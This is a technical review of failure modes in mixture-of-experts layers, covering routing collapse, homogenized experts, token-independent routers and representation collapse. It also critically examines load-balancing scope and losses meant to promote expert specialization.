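A mixture-of-experts layer can waste its experts in several ways, and papers call most of them "collapse". *SimSMoE* (Do, Le and Tran, 2024) defines representation collapse as a state in which either a few experts receive the tokens or all the experts learn similar representations. Counting the tokens each expert receives can reveal only the first problem. *Beyond Independent Optimization* (2026), a survey, warns that "collapse" covers different concepts with different thresholds.

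It helps to distinguish four failures. In routing collapse, a few experts receive most of the tokens. In homogenization, every expert stays in use but they all compute nearly the same function. In a third failure, the load is even but the router's choices don't depend on the token, so the routing is useless. In representation collapse, in the term's original sense, training squeezes the hidden states into a small subspace.

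### Routing collapse

The first section described how routing collapse starts. Xu, Deng and Zeng (2026), in *Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, explain why an expert that falls behind has trouble recovering. Suppose the router applies a softmax to all $N$ scores, and let $a_j$ be how much extra weight on expert $j$ would lower the loss, compared with extra weight on the current mix. Gradient descent raises the expert's score at the rate $p_j a_j$. The softmax then converts a change in score into a change in probability, which multiplies by $p_j$ again. If the other scores hardly move,

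$$\frac{dp_j}{dt} \approx a_j\, p_j^2$$

For a constant advantage $a_j$, the time an expert needs to climb from $\varepsilon$ to a threshold $\theta$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon - 1/\theta$. An expert that starts at 0.1% takes about 12 times as long to reach 5% as one that starts at 1%. Recovery is faster if the busiest of the other experts are doing worse than the less busy ones, because their falling scores raise every other expert's share. The time then grows only with the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, and the expert that starts at 0.1% takes about 2.4 times as long as the one that starts at 1%.

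Xu and colleagues also suppressed single experts in a small transformer that had eight experts per layer and no balancing loss. The suppressed expert's average probability started between 0.5% and 4% and took an average of 796 steps to get back to 5%, counting runs that had not recovered by step 1,024 as 1,024. In a second version, they gave the suppressed expert and the dominant expert the same router gradient on the class of text where the suppressed expert had been most used. Recovery then took 44 steps longer, so an expert's advantage on one kind of text speeds its recovery only modestly. The 5% threshold is arbitrary, though three others gave the same direction of effect.

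Collapse can be temporary and can affect some layers more than others. Zheng and colleagues counted the experts that received no tokens at a given training step in a model with 128 experts per layer. In layer 7, the number took nearly 2,500 steps to fall to 20 without a balancing loss and about 2,000 with one. In layer 14 it took about 3,000 steps. The early layers ended with almost no unused experts even without a balancing loss. This is a lenient test, since an expert that receives a single token counts as used. *Beyond Independent Optimization* cites work by Sha (2026) in which about a third of the expert layers drifted towards using one expert when balancing was weak.

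The clearest sign of routing collapse is uneven load over a large and varied sample, but some related measures can fail to show it. Shazeer and colleagues noted that experts can have equal total router weight and very unequal load, if one receives a few tokens with large weights and another receives many with small weights. The auxiliary balancing loss can also be close to its balanced value when load is very uneven. Suppose a router with four experts gives expert 1 a probability of 0.26 on every token and the others about 0.247 each. With one expert per token, expert 1 receives every token and MaxVio is 3, its maximum, but the loss is only 4 × 0.26 = 1.04, compared with 1 for perfect balance. The loss's gradient still lowers the overloaded expert's score, so *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) goes too far when it concludes from a similar case that the loss fails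 to push towards balance.

Entropy is another common measure, and it matters whether one calculates it for each input or for the whole layer. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz (2026), in *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts*, trained a small classifier to recognize emotions from text, speech and motion, with seven experts and no balancing loss. They measured the effective number of experts by

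$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{7} p_i(x)\log p_i(x)\Big)$$

and found 1.88 out of 7. But this formula counts how many experts a typical input uses. A router that divided the inputs evenly among seven experts, with full confidence each time, would score 1, which is the worst possible result. One that gave all seven experts equal weight on every input would score 7. The load figures are better evidence that this router had collapsed. In the worst run, two experts had the highest weight on 99.1% of test samples, and three never did.

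Letting the three kinds of input attend to one another before they reached the experts raised the effective number to 3.25. Accuracy rose from 66.5% to 67.8%, well within the noise. The most collapsed run with routing data was also the most accurate of the runs without the extra attention. Results varied by up to 13 points between random seeds, so six runs per version could only rule out a gain of more than about seven points. With fewer than 4,000 training examples, idle experts may not have reduced accuracy much, as in the vowel experiments of 1991.

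### Routers that don't depend on the token

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts*, found two opposite failures in translation models with two experts. In one model, the router sent nearly all inputs to the same expert within 200 training steps, with a weight close to 1. In another, the experts had equal loads after about 4,000 steps, but the router gave each a weight of about 0.5 whatever the input, a failure that no measure of load would detect.

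Zuo and colleagues call this random routing, but the weights alone don't show that it is random. A router could give two experts weights of 0.51 and 0.49 for code, and the reverse for prose. Although the weights are nearly equal, a layer that always uses the expert with the higher weight would separate code from prose perfectly. Mutual information between the router's choices and several sets of categories is a better test. Replacing the router's choices with random ones, as Li and colleagues did one layer at a time, tests whether the model depends on those choices.

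Zuo and colleagues trained a version of the Switch Transformer with random assignment, and it translated about as well as versions with learned routing. An ordinary transformer without extra experts also did about as well, so the experts added little whether routing was random or learned. *Self-Routing* (2026) reports that random routing was substantially worse than learned routing in GPT-2-style language models.

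The loss may still not reveal a bad router, because the rest of the network can adapt to it. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (2026) studied gates that choose which earlier tokens a model attends to. A learned gate gave a perplexity of 48.7 and a frozen random one gave 49.8 (37.3 with no gate). The proposed explanation is that the rest of the model, which has about 80 times as many parameters as the gate, learns to compensate for it. Something similar could explain why Roller and colleagues' fixed lookup tables worked so well. But the network can adapt to an arbitrary rule only if the rule stays the same. If a router made a fresh random choice for every token, its experts would all receive the same mixture of text and would have no rule to adapt to.

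### Homogenization

Experts that receive similar tokens are less likely to diverge. In *SimSMoE*, Do and colleagues found that pairs of experts with more tokens in common had more similar outputs, as measured by CKA. The causation could also run the other way, since the router may send the same tokens to experts that have become alike. According to *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), Guo and colleagues found that standard balancing losses led to overlapping experts and overly uniform routing.

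Load, mutual information and silencing an expert all fail to detect homogenization, as the four identical experts in case B showed. The signs of it are that two experts give similar outputs on the same tokens and that preventing the router from choosing one of them does little damage. There is no natural cutoff for when experts are too similar. *SimSMoE* penalizes a pair of experts when their CKA exceeds a threshold tuned for each model.

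Homogeneous experts waste parameters, but they don't always make worse predictions. Zuo and colleagues responded to random routing by building it into their model, THOR, which picks two experts per layer at random for each training batch and penalizes differences between the resulting predictions. On English-to-Vietnamese translation, THOR scored 34.0 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations), compared with 31.7 for a Switch Transformer and 31.3 for an ordinary transformer. Part of this gain probably comes from the penalty, which discourages overfitting. An ordinary transformer trained with another method that discourages overfitting scored 32.5.

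### Representation collapse

Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, introduced the term for these models, and they meant a change in the hidden states. They considered a layer that sends each token to one expert, $k$, and passes on

$$x' = x + p_k E_k(x)$$

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $x'$. The hidden state $x$ affects $x'$ directly, through the expert's computation, and through the weight $p_k$, which the router computes from $x$. With $J_k$ for the expert's Jacobian, the chain rule gives

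$$\nabla_x L = \big(g + p_k J_k^\top g\big) + \big(E_k(x)\cdot g\big)\,\nabla_x p_k$$

The last term is the part that comes through the router. For a softmax over $N$ scores $r_j\cdot x$, the gradient of $p_k$ is $p_k\sum_j(\delta_{kj}-p_j)\,r_j$, where $\delta_{kj}$ is 1 if $j=k$ and 0 otherwise. The router's part is therefore

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} c_j\, r_j, \qquad c_j = p_k(\delta_{kj}-p_j)\,\big(E_k(x)\cdot g\big)$$

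This is a combination of the $N$ router rows with coefficients $c_j$ that add up to zero, so it lies in the same space of at most $N-1$ dimensions for every token. Chi and colleagues' model had 32 experts and 768-dimensional hidden states.

If the expert's output lowers the loss, $E_k(x)\cdot g$ is negative, and gradient descent moves $x$ towards $r_k$ and away from the other rows. The hidden state isn't itself a parameter, so this happens through the weights of earlier layers. Tokens that share an expert move closer together. Chi and colleagues warned that this could make the hidden states lose most of their dimensions and make tokens with the same expert hard to tell apart.

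The derivation shows a pull towards the router rows, which is weaker than a collapse. The first part of the gradient can point in any direction, and the router's part doesn't remove existing variation outside its small space. The pull also fades as the router becomes confident, because every $c_j$ goes to zero as $p_k$ approaches 1. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's experiment, which discarded the weaker directions of the hidden states, is also evidence against a literal collapse, because those states varied in far more directions than there were experts.

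To measure the effect, Chi and colleagues compared how much hidden states vary within each group, $\Sigma_W$, with how much the groups' averages vary, $\Sigma_B$:

$$\text{RC} = \operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{+}\big)$$

where $\Sigma_B^{+}$ is a pseudo-inverse and lower values mean more collapse. RC declined throughout the training of a standard model, though it stayed well above zero. But RC also falls when the groups move apart. If the averages end up twice as far from each other and nothing changes within the groups, RC drops to a quarter. If the groups are the tokens sent to each expert, that is also what one would expect from routing that separates different kinds of input.

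#### The remedy and what came after

Their remedy, X-MoE, computes the scores in a smaller space. A matrix $P$ compresses the hidden state to half as many dimensions as there are experts (16 in this case), and the score is a cosine:

$$z_i = \frac{(Px)\cdot e_i}{\lVert Px\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert}$$

where $e_i$ is a short vector for expert $i$. The router divides these scores by a learned temperature before the softmax. Taking the cosine prevents an expert from winning tokens just because its vector is long. In a model trained to fill in missing words in 94 languages, perplexity fell from 19.02 to 18.72, and the average score on seven multilingual benchmarks rose from 63.8 to 65.3. RC rose during training instead of falling.

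By the original argument about dimensions, this should have made things worse, because the router's gradient now passes through $P$, which restricts it to 16 dimensions instead of 32. Perhaps the method helps because the pull no longer reaches the other 752 dimensions, or perhaps the benefit has little to do with collapse. The two ingredients helped only when combined. On a test of logical inference, a version with both scored 72.2%, versions with only one scored 71.4% and 71.5%, and a version with neither scored 71.6%.

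Later papers changed the meaning of the term. *On the Role of Discrete Representation in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Do, Pham and colleagues, 2024) repeats the derivation but describes the problem as experts converging to similar outputs. The derivation doesn't imply that, because the router's gradient lies in the span of the router rows even if the experts compute completely different functions. The similar router rows that Ahrac and colleagues found would only make that span effectively smaller.

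*Statistical Advantages of Perturbing Cosine Router in Mixture of Experts* (2024) proves that this remedy has a weakness. With a cosine router, the error in estimating the experts can shrink as slowly as $1/\log^{\tau}(n)$ for $n$ data points and some positive $\tau$. If $\tau = 1$, halving the error requires squaring the amount of data. Adding noise to the two lengths in the denominator, which practitioners already did for stability, makes the error shrink at a much faster polynomial rate, provided the experts meet certain conditions.

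### How balancing can prevent division by subject

Balancing is a good cure for routing collapse. Its effect on specialization depends on how much text goes into each calculation of the loss.

In case B of the four-expert example, experts 1 and 2 share the code and experts 3 and 4 share the prose. Over a mixed batch, the balancing loss is 1, the minimum. If a batch contains only code, half of its tokens go to expert 1 and half to expert 2, so the loss is 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2. The loss is also 2 for an all-prose batch. The layer is perfectly balanced overall, but the loss penalizes its useful specialization whenever a batch contains only one kind of text. The two penalties don't cancel, because one changes how the router treats code and the other changes how it treats prose. To bring the loss down to 1 in both batches, the router would have to spread each kind of text over all four experts, as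 in case A.

Real batches fall in between. If a batch has $n$ documents of equal length, each equally likely to be code or prose, the average loss for case B is

$$1 + \frac{1}{n}$$

That is 2 for one document, 1.25 for four and 1.002 for 512. Most of the unwanted penalty disappears with the first few dozen documents, if they are independent. The penalty applies only to differences between batches. A router can still send punctuation to one expert and names to another, because every document contains both.

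MaxVio depends on scope in the same way. Wang and colleagues calculate it over a whole validation set and over each training batch. In case B, it would be 0 over all the data and 1 in an all-code batch.

#### Small and global batches

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demons in the Detail* that common training software calculates the balancing loss over very small batches. It splits each training batch (the global batch) into micro-batches on different chips, calculates the loss within each, and averages the results. A micro-batch may hold only a few sequences, often from the same source. They instead add up the expert counts across chips before calculating the loss, which only requires each chip to share one number per expert. When there aren't enough chips to cover the global batch at once, a buffer accumulates the counts over successive steps.

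They trained models of three sizes. In the table, scope is the number of sequences over which the loss counts expert use. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam described earlier, and GSM8K tests grade-school math.

| Model (total / active parameters) | Training tokens | Scope | Perplexity | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 / 0.6 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 41.63 | 13.57 |
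| | | 32 | 8.062 | 42.08 | 15.01 |
| | | 512 | 8.038 | 43.48 | 15.31 |
| 3.4 / 0.6 billion | 400 billion | 4 | 7.347 | 48.97 | 21.30 |
| | | 512 | 7.198 | 49.84 | 25.40 |
| 15 / 2.5 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 59.99 | 48.07 |
| | | 512 | 5.603 | 60.78 | 54.28 |
| 43 / 6.6 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 54.98 | 42.08 |
| | | 128, with buffer | 5.779 | 57.30 | 46.32 |

Perplexity fell by between 1.4% and 3% in each comparison. The benchmark scores mostly rose, although a Chinese exam score for the 15-billion-parameter model barely changed (64.4 and 64.3). As the formula would suggest, each further increase in scope helped less, with little improvement beyond 128 sequences. Loss-free balancing was even more sensitive to scope. In the smallest model, its perplexity was 8.521 when the biases responded to 4 sequences and 8.080 when they responded to 512.

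A larger scope contains more tokens as well as more varied ones, so the improvement could have come from less noisy counts. Qiu and colleagues tested this by drawing tokens at random from the global batch, but only as many as a micro-batch holds. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as the 8.038 with the full global batch. In the longer run, perplexity was 7.383 with micro-batches of 2 sequences, 7.214 with the random draw and 7.198 with the global batch. Variety therefore accounts for more than 90% of the gain in both cases. Weakening the penalty did not achieve the same gain, since the best of three weights gave a perplexity of 8.154 with a scope of 4.

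The timing mattered too. In a run of 100,000 steps, switching from a scope of 2 to 512 after 10,000 steps gave a perplexity of 7.283, only a little over half of the possible improvement. Routing that settles early seems hard to undo by loosening the constraint. But tightening it halfway through, from 512 to 2, erased nearly all of the model's advantage and left it with a perplexity of 7.373.

#### Subject preferences

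Qiu and colleagues then measured how often each expert received tokens from different subjects. With micro-batch balancing, most experts received about the same share of the English literature tokens, and none received more than 15% of the tokens from code or mathematics. With global balancing, many experts received over 20% of the mathematics tokens. An even share is 6.25% when each token goes to 4 of 64 experts, as in the smallest model. Chinese conversation, law and literature shared many of their busiest experts, few of which were also among the busiest for code. The router also gave its chosen experts higher scores than with micro-batch balancing.

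This is evidence only of routing specialization. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they relied mainly on selection frequencies, and they did not compare the experts' outputs or remove any experts. The looser constraint produced both the preferences and the lower perplexity, so the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other.

They suggest that micro-batch balancing is one reason earlier studies found experts that specialize in tokens but not in subjects. That would help explain the conflicting reports of 2024. It also fits Zhou and colleagues' comparison of six models, in which Qwen3-30B-A3B had the strongest subject preferences. According to Zheng and colleagues, the Qwen3 models use global balancing. But the six models differ in many other ways, and OLMoE has subject preferences despite its conventional auxiliary loss.

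#### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek independently reached a similar conclusion. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) compares two 16-billion-parameter models, one with an auxiliary loss that balances expert load within each sequence and one with loss-free balancing over whole batches. It plots each expert's load, divided by the even share, for three subjects in a standard collection of text. Expert loads varied more between subjects in the loss-free model, but the report gives no summary number for the difference.

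Those two models differ in method and scope. A further experiment separates the effects of each by adding an auxiliary loss that balances load over the whole batch. In models with 1 billion parameters, the prediction error was 2.258 with sequence balancing and 2.253 with either this batch-wise penalty or the loss-free bias. At 3 billion parameters, it was 2.085 with sequence balancing and 2.080 with both of the others. So when the scope is the same, it makes little difference whether the model balances load with a penalty or a bias. Some of the advantage that the first section reported for loss-free balancing may therefore come from its wider scope rather than from keeping the penalty's gradient out of the router.

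Balancing over large batches can slow training by overloading individual chips whose own sequences favor a few experts. In Qiu and colleagues' largest model, each training step took 5.8% longer, mostly for this reason. Adding back a micro-batch penalty at 1% of the usual weight reduced the slowdown to 2.6%, and perplexity rose only from 5.779 to 5.795. DeepSeek-V3, like DeepSeek-V4, keeps a very weak penalty on each sequence, as *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* notes. The load can also shift once a model is in use, for instance if most users ask for code. DeepSeek handles this by running extra copies of experts.

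Balancing over small batches probably also makes experts more alike, since it gives them all the same mixture of subjects. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor DeepSeek measured this.

### Reading the measurements together

No single measurement distinguishes a healthy layer from all of these failures, so the table below combines four. It assumes the controls described earlier and a sample large and varied enough to include every kind of text. The table omits representation collapse because none of the four measures how many directions the hidden states occupy.

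Some reference points follow from arithmetic, such as the even share, the maximum of MaxVio and the mutual information expected by chance. The cut-offs marked † are conventions and don't transfer well between models. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz count an expert as used if it is the top choice for more than 1% of samples, which is reasonable with seven experts. With 128 experts, the even share of top choices is 0.78%, so a perfectly balanced layer would count as having no used experts. *Beyond Independent Optimization* flags experts that receive less than $k/N$ of the tokens. That is the average, so any imbalanced layer has at least one flagged expert. The table uses a tenth of the even share, which adjusts for the number of experts but is just as arbitrary.

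| Load | Routing specialization | Output similarity | Effect of barring an expert | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All experts above a tenth of the even share† | Mutual information clearly above chance† | Low for all pairs† | Much more harm to some kinds of text than to others | Useful division |
| A few experts busy on every kind of text, the rest still in use | Weak for the busy experts, stronger for the rest | Low between busy experts and the rest† | Busy experts: harm to every kind. Others: harm mainly to particular kinds | Common core |
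| Roughly even | Anything from none to the maximum | High for many pairs† | Little harm, although silencing the same expert does harm | Homogenized |
| Some experts below a tenth of the even share† | Can be high among the active experts | Says little about idle experts, which have barely trained | Idle experts: none. Active experts: harm | Partly dead |
| Nearly all tokens go to the same $k$ experts | Close to zero | Says little, for the same reason | Busy experts: severe harm to every kind. Others: almost none | Collapsed |
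| Roughly even | At chance for every set of categories tried | Can be low or high | Similar for every kind; choosing experts at random does no extra harm | Router doesn't depend on the token |

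## Whether training for more specialization improves performance

The gains from balancing load over larger batches don't show whether specialization itself helps. A more direct test is to make a training change meant to make experts differ and see whether the model improves. Most groups that have tried this report gains. But a penalty meant to separate experts can also change how evenly the router spreads tokens, how concentrated its probabilities are and how large the layer's output is. Any of these changes could improve the model even if specialization doesn't.

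### Pushing expert outputs apart

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, argue that the auxiliary balancing loss starts a vicious circle. It sends tokens to experts that don't suit them, so the experts learn from similar material and their outputs converge. The router then gets a weaker training signal for choosing between experts, and the balancing loss increasingly determines where tokens go. The weaker signal is consistent with the router's gradient given earlier, which vanishes when all the selected experts produce the same output.

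They add two losses to break the circle. The orthogonality loss takes each pair of experts selected for a token and penalizes the part of one output that lies along the other. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$L_o = \sum_x \sum_{i\neq j\in T} \left\lVert \frac{E_i(x)\cdot E_j(x)}{\lVert E_j(x)\rVert^2}\,E_j(x)\right\rVert^2 = \sum_x \sum_{i\neq j\in T} \lVert E_i(x)\rVert^2 \cos^2\big(E_i(x),E_j(x)\big)$$

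The variance loss rewards routing weights that differ from one token to the next:

$$L_v = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_x\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p_i(x)-\bar p_i\big)^2$$

where $\bar p_i$ is expert $i$'s average weight over the batch, and unselected experts have a weight of zero.

Neither loss measures quite what its name suggests. The first compares only experts that process the same token, so in a layer that uses one expert per token it is always zero, even if all the experts are identical. It also falls if the output vectors get shorter. In the second, the inner sum equals $\sum_i p_i(x)^2 - 1/N$ if the average weights are even. With 6 of 64 experts selected, that is 0.15 when the six have equal weights and 0.98 when one has all the weight. A router that gave all the weight to a randomly chosen expert for each token would therefore achieve the best possible value.

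#### The 23.79% figure

Guo and colleagues tested the losses in fine-tuning, not pre-training. They trained three models of about 16 billion parameters (DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Moonlight) separately for each of 11 benchmarks, using 6,000 examples and about 550 steps each time. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them.

Their abstract reports an improvement over the auxiliary loss of "up to 23.79%", but that figure is the mean, not the maximum, of 33 relative gains (11 benchmarks in each of three models), which range from −3% to 123%. The median relative gain is about 16%, and the average absolute gain is 5.8 points.

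The two largest relative gains depend on a poor baseline. Before fine-tuning, DeepSeekMoE solved 28.8% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K. Fine-tuning with the auxiliary loss lowered this to 15.7%, while fine-tuning with the new losses raised it to 35.0%. That counts as a gain of 123%, but compared with the original model it is 22%. The same thing happened on the harder MATH500, where the three scores were 7.3%, 5.5% and 10.8%. In their ablations, dropping every extra loss, including the balancing one, also did better than keeping the balancing loss alone. Four other training methods took part in the comparison, and against the best of these on each test the average gain is 2.3 points. (That is a demanding comparison, since it picks the best rival after the fact.)

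The tests also cut off answers at 512 tokens. Raising the limit to 2,048 increased the original Moonlight's MMLU score from 34% to 45%. The fine-tuned version's lead on MMLU shrank from 6.1 points to 2.5, although its lead on MATH500 grew.

Guo and colleagues report that expert overlap fell by up to 45%, but neither of their two main measures establishes functional specialization. Expert overlap counts how many of the vectors nearest to each token's vector belong to a different expert. Identical experts could score very well on it if the router sent them separate clusters of tokens. The other measure, routing variance, compares each expert's average weight with an even share. As written, its formula measures imbalance, so a perfectly balanced router would score zero however decisive it was.

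Two of their results do favour the method. MaxVio in DeepSeek-V2-Lite was about 2.5 with or without the new losses, so better load balance can't explain the gains there. When Moonlight was trained on a mixture of mathematics, science and code, the method's average lead over the auxiliary loss on five tests was 7.8 points, up from 4.2 when the model was trained for one benchmark at a time. One would expect a larger lead on the mixture if the losses help experts divide up subjects. But the mixture had three times as many examples, and two of the five tests (GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and HumanEval) were also sources of training data.

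#### The same losses in pre-training

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization*, tried Guo and colleagues' losses in pre-training, alongside two of their own. They trained models with 0.4, 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on 30, 30 and 50 billion tokens of web text, in a standard design and in one with a shared expert. Some runs also used the router z-loss, which has no specific connection with specialization. These are the perplexities:

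| Losses added to load balancing | Standard, 0.4B | Standard, 1.1B | Standard, 7B | Shared expert, 0.4B | Shared expert, 1.1B | Shared expert, 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.01 | 12.50 | 9.68 | 13.54 | 12.33 | 9.56 |
| Orthogonality and variance | 14.27 | 12.71 | 9.84 | 13.76 | 12.51 | 9.81 |
| Specialization and coupling | 13.75 | 12.27 | 9.48 | 13.37 | 12.16 | 9.47 |
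| z-loss | 13.80 | 12.33 | 9.52 | 13.40 | 12.07 | 9.46 |
| z-loss, orthogonality and variance | 14.15 | 12.67 | 9.82 | 13.69 | 12.36 | 9.77 |
| z-loss, specialization and coupling | 13.63 | 12.17 | 9.42 | 13.30 | 11.99 | 9.39 |

The orthogonality and variance losses raised perplexity in all 12 comparisons, by 1.5% to 3.3%. Hu and colleagues were testing them as a rival to their own method. They applied the two losses together, so the table doesn't show which one raised perplexity. They suspect the variance loss, because it can make routing too sharp too early. The variance loss may also waste experts, since it rewards giving one of the selected experts all the weight.

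In fine-tuning, the same two losses helped, but much less than in the original study. Hu and colleagues found average gains of 0.9 points for DeepSeekMoE and 0.8 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite over eight benchmarks, while Guo and colleagues had found gains of 8.1 and 5.0 over 11 benchmarks. The two studies used different tests and training data, and their baseline scores also differed. With the auxiliary loss, DeepSeek-V2-Lite scored 54% on MMLU in the later study and 33% in the earlier one. The lower score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and a baseline that weak is easier to improve on.

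The z-loss did the opposite. It lowered perplexity in every pre-training comparison but reduced the average fine-tuning score by 1.6 to 4.4 points in three models. A result from one stage of training is therefore weak evidence about the other.

#### Specialization and coupling losses

The specialization loss penalizes similar activity inside experts, not similar outputs. If $h_i(x)$ is the vector of neuron activations in expert $i$, just before $W_i^{\text{down}}$, the loss is

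$$L_{sp} = \sum_x\sum_{i\neq j\in T}\cos^2\big(h_i(x),h_j(x)\big)$$

summed over layers. The reasoning is that if two experts have the same activations $h$ on a token, their combined output, ignoring routing weights, is $(W_i^{\text{down}}+W_j^{\text{down}})h$, which a single expert could produce. Hu and colleagues also prove that the cosine between the two experts' gradients for $W^{\text{down}}$ on that token equals the cosine between their activations. They conclude that the penalty sends the experts along different learning paths.

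But this cosine, like a comparison of weights, depends on the arbitrary order of neurons. A copy of an expert with its neurons shuffled could have activations, and therefore gradients, nearly perpendicular to the original's. The loss can thus fall to almost zero without any functional specialization.

The coupling loss is supposed to encourage tokens to follow consistent paths, so that a given expert in one layer leads to a given expert in the next. For each expert $i$ in layer $\ell$, it multiplies the router's probability for that expert by the probability for each expert $j$ in the next layer, and rewards the $k$ largest products. With the probabilities taken from a softmax over all $N$ experts,

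$$L_{cp} = -\sum_x\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\in T^{\ell+1}} p_i^{\ell}(x)\,p_j^{\ell+1}(x)$$

The $k$ largest products involve the same experts $j$ whatever $i$ is, namely the $k$ most probable ones in the next layer. And the probabilities $p_i^{\ell}$ add up to 1. The formula therefore simplifies to

$$L_{cp} = -\sum_x\sum_{\ell}\sum_{j\in T^{\ell+1}} p_j^{\ell+1}(x)$$

which is just the total probability on the selected experts in every layer after the first. Nothing in it depends on which expert follows which. It rewards decisive routing, and a router that sent every token to the same $k$ experts would satisfy it perfectly. In these models it may also help in a more mundane way. The layer uses the same probabilities as output weights without rescaling them, so moving probability onto the selected experts makes the layer's contribution larger.

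Most of the improvement came from the coupling loss. In the standard 1.1-billion-parameter model, perplexity was 12.50 with load balancing alone, 12.44 with the specialization loss, 12.33 with the coupling loss and 12.27 with both. The z-loss alone also gave 12.33. In the shared-expert model with the z-loss, adding the specialization loss lowered perplexity only from 12.07 to 12.05. Repeated runs with different random seeds varied by 0.01 to 0.02, so some of these effects are real but small. The largest improvement Hu and colleagues report, 2.7%, compares the full set of losses with load balancing alone, so it includes the z-loss's effect. Compared with runs that already used the z-loss, their two losses together lowered perplexity by 0.7% to 1.3%.

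Their theory also describes a somewhat different model from the ones they trained. It shows that if one expert has a lower loss than the others on a token, gradient descent raises that expert's score, which makes routing more decisive and gives the expert more of the tokens it is good at. The proof assumes the 1991 competitive objective, a weighted average of the experts' separate losses, but the trained models use the blended objective.

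The fine-tuning results are better than the perplexities would lead one to expect. The specialization and coupling losses raised average scores by 3.9 points for DeepSeekMoE, 4.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 3.8 for Ling-mini. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 38 billion tokens, HumanEval rose from 92.1% to 95.7%, which is six more problems out of 164, and the average MMLU score rose by 0.9 points. As evidence of specialization, they mostly report the quantities that the losses optimize. They also report routing stability, which can be high even when the experts are not specialized at all. The share of tokens that kept the same top expert over 1,000 training steps rose from 47.5% to 49.0% early in training and from 90.1% to 90.7% late.

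#### A similarity penalty in small models

The oldest of these methods, from 2024, is the penalty on pairs of experts with high CKA. Do and colleagues trained models with between 4 and 134 million parameters for 50,000 steps to predict text one character at a time. They tested the penalty with each combination of three routing methods, three architectures and two datasets. Error fell in all 18 cases, by 0.01 to 0.03 bits per character from baselines of 1.10 to 1.27. In 11 of them the improvement was 0.01, the smallest difference visible after rounding. Accuracy after fine-tuning rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points on four text-classification tasks.

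The direction of the effect is consistent, but the comparison isn't quite even because Do and colleagues tuned the penalty's threshold and frequency while leaving the baselines at their default settings. The penalty acts on the experts' outputs after a small extra network transforms them, and that network may learn to make the outputs look different while the experts stay the same. Because CKA ignores rotation, the penalty can also penalize experts even when their outputs are opposite.

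The paper argues that the method can't do worse than ordinary training, because the penalty switches off when experts are different enough. This doesn't follow, because while the penalty is on, it can push the experts away from the weights that predict text best.

### Pushing router rows apart

Omi and colleagues leave the experts alone and change the router. Their method, SimBal, replaces the auxiliary balancing loss with

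$$L = \lVert WW^\top - I\rVert_1$$

the sum of the absolute differences between $WW^\top$ and the identity matrix. It is zero when the router's rows have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The loss doesn't depend on the tokens at all, yet it kept every expert in use.

Such a router is meant to preserve the angles between tokens, so that similar tokens go to similar experts and fewer experts have to learn the same thing. But it preserves angles only for the part of the hidden state that lies in the space spanned by the router's rows, which in the larger model has 32 dimensions out of 1,536.

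SimBal lowered perplexity compared with the auxiliary loss, from 14.09 to 13.69 in a 627-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens and from 8.52 to 8.30 in a 3.1-billion-parameter model trained on 79 billion tokens. Both SimBal models reached the final error of their auxiliary-loss counterparts with about 36% fewer tokens. SimBal also made expert outputs less similar, though it does not directly optimize for this.

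Taken alone, this would be fairly good evidence that less redundant experts make a better model. An appendix gives a simpler explanation. It compares several ways to balance the smaller model:

| Balancing method | Perplexity | Experts used within a sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auxiliary loss | 14.086 | 100% |
| SimBal | 13.685 | 100% |
| Loss-free | 13.708 | 50.5% |
| Loss-free and SimBal | 13.695 | 75.5% |
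| Loss-free and auxiliary loss | 14.154 | 99.7% |

Loss-free balancing alone achieves 94% of SimBal's improvement. The remaining difference of 0.023 is smaller than the 0.031 change from increasing SimBal's own weight tenfold. Results are good without the auxiliary loss and bad with it, so most of the gain probably comes from removing it. Omi and colleagues used a fixed weight of 0.01 for that loss, based on earlier work, and a lower weight might have done less harm. Balancing over a larger batch, which lowered perplexity by a similar percentage in other models, might also have closed the gap with SimBal.

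The loss-free model also seems to divide work among its experts differently. It used all of them over the whole validation set but only half in a typical sequence, so its routing must depend a good deal on the text. SimBal used all its experts in nearly every sequence, yet the two models had almost the same perplexity. The appendix doesn't give output similarity for the loss-free model. If its experts were as similar as those trained with the auxiliary loss, that would be strong evidence that output similarity had little to do with the improvement.

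SimBal's advantage is less clear in fine-tuning. When Guo and colleagues tried it on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it beat the auxiliary loss on three of five tests and lost on the other two.

#### Competition between neighbours

GatePro, by Zheng and colleagues, works at a much larger scale. For each expert, it finds the other expert with the most similar router row. On each token, it subtracts a constant $\lambda$ from the lower of the two experts' scores, so that the layer rarely selects both.

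The paper gives a typical $\lambda$ of $10^{-4}$, which would do almost nothing, because it could change the selection only when two scores differed by less than 0.0001. Since the paper also says that the penalty "effectively eliminates" the losing expert, the value may be a misprint for $10^4$. If $10^{-4}$ is correct, the reported gains are probably noise.

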